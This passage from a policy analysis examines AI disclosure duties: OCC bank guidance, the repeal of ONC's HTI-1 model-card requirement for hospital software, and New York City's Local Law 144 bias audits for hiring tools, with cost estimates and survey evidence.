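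The OCC (2026) advises its examiners to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may adapt its checks when it relies on a supplier's model that keeps changing. But the wording is "may" throughout, so an examiner who finds that a bank never tested its chatbot would have to object under a more general rule.

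### Whether weaker disclosure rules move the work to deployers

Companies that sell AI compliance tools and services often argue that weaker transparency rules shift the work to deployers. McLaughlin, in *If AI transparency rules weaken, enterprise tech teams will inherit the risk*, makes a version of this argument about Europe, and HealthLeaders makes a similar one about American hospitals. McLaughlin's article gives no data, and he works for UnlikelyAI, an AI company that could gain business if readers followed the article's buying advice.

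The argument is partly about who is responsible for errors and partly about who does the testing. It is largely right about responsibility, since a deployer usually remains answerable for what it does with a tool, and standard contracts leave it with most of the cost of errors. But a deployer can be responsible for an error without having done anything to find it, so evidence about liability cannot show that deployers test more.

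There is little evidence that deployers are testing models more when they buy or adopt them. In KPMG's *Global Third-Party Risk Management Survey* (2026), 52% of respondents said they concentrate their spending on supplier risk in areas that include risk assessment and background checks. However, KPMG sells such services, and the figure covers every kind of supplier and does not show an increase. Fifth Quadrant's *AI Governance* gives Australian organisations an average score of 44 out of 100 for responsible AI practices in 2026, up from 43 a year earlier. The score does not measure hours or money, but a large rise in testing would probably have increased it more.

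The evidence that work goes undone is somewhat better. Few Australian organisations had assessed suppliers' claims, and most of the American financial professionals did not fully know which suppliers used AI. Ncontracts also found that institutions were taking on more suppliers, but the teams that check them were not growing to match. However, each result describes one moment, and none compares the same organisations before and after a disclosure rule changed, so they cannot show that weaker rules caused the gap.

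Given these findings, many deployers would probably not replace information they lost. In KPMG's survey, complying with regulation was also the most common reason for companies' approach to supplier risk, at 48%. If governments loosened the rules for deployers as well as developers, some of the existing checks might stop.

The 18% figure is also not enough to establish whether a developer's duty saves money, because that depends on how much deployers would otherwise spend. In the earlier example, the duty cost $2.7 million for 500 deployers, including the time they spent reading the developer's report. Suppose that 18% of them, or 90, would otherwise investigate the model. If each spent $200,000, the duty would save a net $15.3 million. If each spent only $10,000, they would spend $900,000 in total, a third of the cost of the duty. The break-even point is $30,000 per investigating deployer,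 but the survey did not collect data on what an assessment cost.

A better survey would follow the same organisations for several years and ask about each AI tool they bought. It would record the hours they spent testing, the evidence they requested and received, and the errors they found once the tool was in use. If a disclosure rule were weakened and deployers took over the testing, hours per tool should rise. If nobody took it over, hours would stay flat and more tools would go into use untested. The researchers would also need a comparison group in a country where the rules had not changed, because testing might rise everywhere as AI became more important.

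Researchers could run this test in reverse when the EU's postponed rules take effect. From December 2027, companies that sell credit-scoring AI will have to give banks accuracy figures. Banks that had been producing such figures themselves should then need fewer hours per tool, while the others would save no time and might spend slightly more reading the new document.

Researchers could also use the American guidance to study what happens when supervisors expect less of deployers. They could compare how often banks with slightly less and slightly more than $30 billion in assets validated purchased models before and after April 2026. If validation fell only among the smaller banks, that would suggest they had been doing it mainly because their supervisors expected it.

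## Two mandates in practice: hospital software and hiring tools

American bank supervisors tried to influence suppliers through their customers, but two other American rules put duties directly on either the supplier or the customer. HTI-1, a federal rule for hospital record software, required the companies that sell the software to disclose facts about their predictive tools. New York City's Local Law 144 required employers to obtain and publish bias audits of the hiring tools they use. The federal government has now repealed the disclosure duty, partly because it had no evidence that anyone used the information. In New York, a 2024 study of 391 employers found only 18 published audits.

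Both rules were written with narrow tools in mind, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis or ranks job applicants. The company that sells such a tool often trained the model too, so its position is much like that of a general-purpose model's developer.

### What software companies had to tell hospitals

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. The programme is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. The California Department of Justice (2026) notes that nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals use certified products.

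HTI-1 added a new condition to the programme from January 2025. If a company's certified software came with its own predictive tool, the company had to show users 31 "source attributes", or facts about the tool. The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) starts with the developer's name, the source of its funding and the kind of output the tool produces. The full set amounted to a model card, and a hospital could have used it to check a readmission score in several ways:

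| Type of information | What a hospital could find out |
|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | Who paid for the tool, and what exactly it predicts |
| Intended use and patients | Whether the score covers children as well as adults |
| Known risks and uses to avoid | Whether the score is unreliable for some patients |
| Training data and inputs | Whether the patients in the data resemble the hospital's own |
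| Fairness | What the company did to look for bias |
| Validation and performance | How well the tool predicted real outcomes, and who tested it |
| Maintenance and updates | How often the company checks that the tool still works |

Even the description of a tool's output can matter. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a tool for finding patients who needed extra care missed many Black patients. It used healthcare costs to estimate medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A hospital that knew the tool predicted costs might have questioned it before the researchers did.

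HTI-1 also required companies to manage risks such as unreliable results, unfairness and security weaknesses. But it set no minimum accuracy, and companies could mark some entries as unavailable, including the one on external validation. Even an entry marked unavailable could help a hospital that would not otherwise have thought to ask about external validation.

HTI-1 did not require disclosure from a start-up that sold a sepsis alert directly to hospitals, without certified record software. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered a tool for summarising doctors' notes, because a summary is not obviously a prediction or a recommendation.

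### The repeal of the model card

In December 2025, ONC published its proposal to remove the disclosure and risk-management duties as part of a larger rule called HTI-5. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December. The duties will therefore have lasted just under two years.

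ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. ONC reversed its position on many requirements but still removed the model card, although a large majority of public comments on that part opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes in the final rule.

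### The agency's four reasons

The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), cites President Trump's executive order on removing barriers to AI and then gives four further reasons. (ASTP/ONC was the office's name at the time.)

1. Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. The office knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one.
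2. The expected benefits had not appeared. The office had once estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.
3. The duty applied to certified record software but not to many other companies that sell similar AI to hospitals.
4. Software companies had said that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

Critics answer the first point by saying that clinicians were never the main readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article by the company founder Michael Craige, argues that the attributes were for procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed standard facts to compare suppliers and audit tools. Some of the public comments made the same argument. This argument resembles the reply to the general criticism that disclosures go unread, since one expert committee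 can read a document for a whole hospital.

This reply covers the doctors and nurses but not the administrators, whom the office also mentioned. The critics' case would be stronger if they could name hospitals that had rejected or changed a tool because of its model card. There is some weak evidence that hospitals use the cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a self-published governance guide for academic medical centres, makes the attributes a required item when a hospital considers a new clinical AI tool. It also reports that several major centres adopted the model card as their standard format, but gives no example of a card changing a decision.

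The office's own evidence is weak too. The duty had been in force for less than a year when the proposal appeared, and hospital committees rarely explain publicly why they rejected a product. The office cites no survey of those committees. It could have asked them which attributes they read, or asked software companies how often anyone opened the cards, before concluding that the information had little value.

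A year was also a short time for the predicted savings on sepsis to appear. Hospitals had to read the cards, choose more accurate tools and install them, and doctors then had to treat patients earlier as a result. There would be no savings if any of these steps failed, but a hospital that had just signed a five-year contract might only have read the cards by then. The missing savings cast more doubt on the $3 billion forecast than on model cards in general.

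The problem raised in the third reason is real. A hospital choosing between a health-record company's sepsis alert and a start-up's would have received 31 facts about one and perhaps none about the other. HTI-5 removes this unfairness by letting both companies withhold the facts. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to extend the disclosure duty to everyone. The California Department of Justice replied that certification standards influence the whole industry anyway, because so many hospitals buy certified software.

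Neither side measured the effect on innovation. The office relied on what software companies had told it, while California argued that hospitals will adopt AI more readily if they can trust it. Both effects could be real, and the proposal gives no way to tell which is larger.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the office kept its arguments about clinicians and compliance costs in the final rule. The office added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and a rule against discrimination does not cover a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

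### How much the model card cost

The estimated savings from HTI-5 are much larger than the cost of model cards, but they cover the whole rule. Becker's Hospital Review reported an estimate of $1.53 billion for the proposal, and Pennic gives $1.55 billion for the final rule. The second figure is a present value, the worth in today's money of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely.

The proposal contains a separate estimate for removing the model card and risk-management duties, of $6.8 million to $58.4 million a year. It covers 232 certified products from 183 companies. ASTP/ONC calculated it in these steps:

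1. The software features behind the duties took 2,200 to 4,600 hours to build. Maintaining them takes 12% of that each year, and the repeal would remove 80% of the maintenance, saving 211 to 442 hours per product.
2. Companies would save up to 1,085 hours a year on updating the attributes and up to 285 hours on risk management.
3. The total is therefore 211 to 1,812 hours per product. At $139 an hour, this comes to about $29,000 to $252,000.

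The proposal's other changes to certification criteria would also have saved money. Its yearly savings estimates for removing and revising criteria add up to between $82 million and $184 million. The model card and risk management account for 8% of the lower total and 32% of the higher. The final rule removed fewer criteria, so these shares may not apply to it.

The estimate counts only the software companies' time. California objected that the office had ignored the burden on hospitals, which may have to collect the same information themselves. The table shows how many hours a year each hospital would have to spend collecting it to cancel out the savings, if its staff also cost $139 an hour.

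| Hospitals that collect the information themselves | Hours each, using the low estimate | Hours each, using the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98 | 841 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 420 |
| 3,000 | 16 | 140 |

If 1,000 hospitals each spent 49 hours a year questioning suppliers, the repeal would save nothing on the low estimate. A hospital with ten predictive tools could easily spend that long, which is just over one working week. On the high estimate, the savings would disappear only if each hospital spent more than ten weeks, which is much less likely. The calculation leaves out the time suppliers would need to answer 1,000 separate sets of questions.

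If hospitals do not replace the information at all, the repeal saves the full amount. Whether the repeal is worthwhile then depends on how many errors the model cards would have prevented, which nobody has measured.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The California attorney general began an inquiry in August 2022 into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic bias in the decision-making tools they buy. Many of the hospitals said they relied on their vendors' assessments that the tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated important details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

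The California Department of Justice described these findings in a letter opposing HTI-5 but did not say how many hospitals gave each answer. The inquiry began more than two years before the model card duty, so at least some of the answers probably describe the situation that HTI-1 was meant to improve. The findings support the claim that hospitals lacked information, but they cannot show whether model cards solved the problem.

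The same letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. Of more than 150 responses from members, about 90% rated transparency as important. People who join such a group are likely to care about transparency already, and calling it important in a survey commits them to nothing. The letter also reports that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, had started using the coalition's model cards, which is better evidence of demand. Large health systems may therefore be able to keep getting some of this information without a federal rule.

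*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. It found that 65% used predictive models, and most of those got models from the company that supplied their record software. Among the users, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had done so for bias.

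Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. A poor independent hospital is therefore less likely to test a tool, and it has fewer people who could collect the information that suppliers no longer have to disclose.

ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reported higher figures for 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. A hospital can count as having evaluated its AI without testing every model, which helps explain why Everson and colleagues found that about a third did not test or monitor consistently. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and one hospital's "evaluation" may be far more thorough than another's.

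Both surveys took place before January 2025, so any increase between them came before software companies had to provide model cards. The surveys would be a useful baseline for studying HTI-1's effects, but the model card requirement will end before researchers have had much time to do so.

### What hospitals take over

Hospitals keep their legal duties after the repeal. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination against patients. Its regulations require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. For several of these factors, hospitals could use the HTI-1 attributes to see which tools relied on them. From 28 December, hospitals will still have to make these efforts, but the certification rules will no longer require software companies to give them this information.

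This resembles the rules in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's game that apply only to deployers, where a weak minimum safety standard can backfire. The comparison is loose, because the discrimination rule requires hospitals to make an effort and does not set a minimum level of safety.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. Health record companies have already built the feature and filled in the attributes, so continuing to supply them should cost less than starting from nothing. A small hospital can benefit too if its supplier finds it easier to keep one version of the software for everyone than to remove the cards.

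Hospitals will also have to do more of their own monitoring, and a recent Medicare pilot shows the value of keeping records. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. Medicare's administrators could see this because they kept both sets of results, and the public learned of it through a lawsuit over access to the records. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis alert by recording how often doctors override it and what then happens to the patients.

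### New York City's duty on employers

Local Law 144 places the duty on deployers. The city passed it in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. Before an employer uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote in the city, it must:

- obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor, no more than a year old;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

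The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose it recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. Dividing the women's selection rate of 30% by the men's 40% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to reach a ratio of 0.8 or any other figure. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case. Publishing a bad result is therefore risky, and employers gain little from publishing a good one.

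The audit also covers only one type of fault. A hiring tool that ranked applicants at random would select men and women at similar rates, so it could get an excellent impact ratio. An employer that wanted to know whether the tool found good workers would have to arrange another test.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked from a job seeker's point of view. A team of 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

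An employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot see which tools employers use. A missing audit could therefore mean either that the employer is ignoring the law or that the law does not apply to it, which the researchers call "null compliance". For this reason, the study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law.

The compliance rate could be very high or very low, depending on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 5% used one, about 20 had to publish an audit, and 18 of them did. If half used one, about 196 had to publish, and fewer than one in ten did. A regulator would need a list of the tools in use to tell which rate was closer to the truth.

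Employers also have much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at both a score and a CV can decide that the score carries no more weight than the CV and that the tool therefore needs no audit, even if in practice the recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score.

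This freedom may explain why nearly all the published audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or found a reason the law did not cover it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

### Auditors depend on vendors' and employers' data

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. It concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt, and interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

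Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. An audit needs the tool's scores together with each applicant's sex and ethnic group. The vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the personal details, which many applicants choose not to give. Both companies also have reason to worry about what the auditor might find. The employer has the legal duty but often cannot fulfil it unless the vendor cooperates.

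One solution is for the vendor to commission a single audit and give it to all its customers. The city allows this, though each employer remains responsible for complying. A single audit is cheaper than a separate one for every employer, just as one investigation by a developer is cheaper than 500 by deployers. The auditor can combine data from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the combined result only if it has supplied its own data.

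Combined data can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At each of nine employers, the tool selects 50 men and 47 women, a ratio of 0.94. At the tenth, it selects 50 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.6, perhaps because the job descriptions there favour experience that fewer women have. The combined ratio is 0.91, and all ten employers can publish it. The tenth employer has then complied with the law but may not know that the tool works badly for its own applicants.

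A vendor's audit is therefore a reasonable way to look for inherited risk, but a poor substitute for context-specific testing. Local Law 144 puts the duty on the organisation best placed to do that testing, but allows it to comply with an audit that may include very little of it.

### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation. It relied mainly on complaints from the public, which was unlikely to work well because an applicant who receives no notice usually cannot tell that software rejected the application.

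*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller's audit of the department, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff could call them only potential because, like the student investigators, they were unsure which tools the law covers. Even so, the difference suggests that the department missed many cases it could have followed up.

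Weak enforcement makes it harder to judge the design of the law. An employer that expected no inspection had little reason to pay for an audit, however the law defined a covered tool. Better enforcement might have produced many more audits, or it might have led more employers to write down why their tools were exempt.

### Comparing the two duties

| | HTI-1, for hospital software | Local Law 144, for hiring tools |
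|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The company that supplies the software | The employer that uses the tool |
| What it must produce | 31 facts about each predictive tool, and risk management | A yearly bias audit, a public summary and notices to candidates |
| Who receives the information | Users of the software, including hospital staff | The public and job applicants |
| How a regulator finds those with the duty | They apply for certification | It has no list and relies mainly on complaints |
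| Evidence about the result | 232 products certified; no public evidence of use | 18 audits and 13 notices from 391 employers |

The clearest difference is how easily a regulator could find the companies that had to comply. ONC had 183 software companies on a public list, and each needed a certificate to sell to most hospitals. New York City had a very large number of employers to regulate, and each could decide privately that the law did not apply. This favours putting a disclosure duty on suppliers, at least for facts that are the same for every customer.

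But an easily enforced duty can still fail if nobody uses the information it produces. Certification could ensure that software displayed a model card, but not that a hospital committee read it. New York's law had the opposite problem, since most employers had not published audits for applicants to use. Requiring suppliers to give deployers their test results, and deployers to record how they used them, would deal with both problems, though it would cost more than either existing rule.

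The two cases do not prove that duties on suppliers work better, because the rules also differed in their subject, readers, penalties and enforcement effort. New York's results might have been much closer to those of HTI-1 if the city had required every employer to register its hiring tools. If ONC had let software companies decide privately whether their tools were predictive, many model cards might never have appeared.

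Nobody compared hospitals that received model cards with similar hospitals that did not, or hiring in New York with hiring in a city without the law. It is therefore impossible to say whether either rule led organisations to choose better tools, or how much testing they would have done without the rule.

The results also apply less well to general-purpose models, which have no single task to check. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise 50 CVs and then chooses whom to interview, an auditor may have no score from which to calculate selection rates. A model card for the chatbot could report known biases in how it describes men and women, but the employer would still have to check the summaries against the original CVs.
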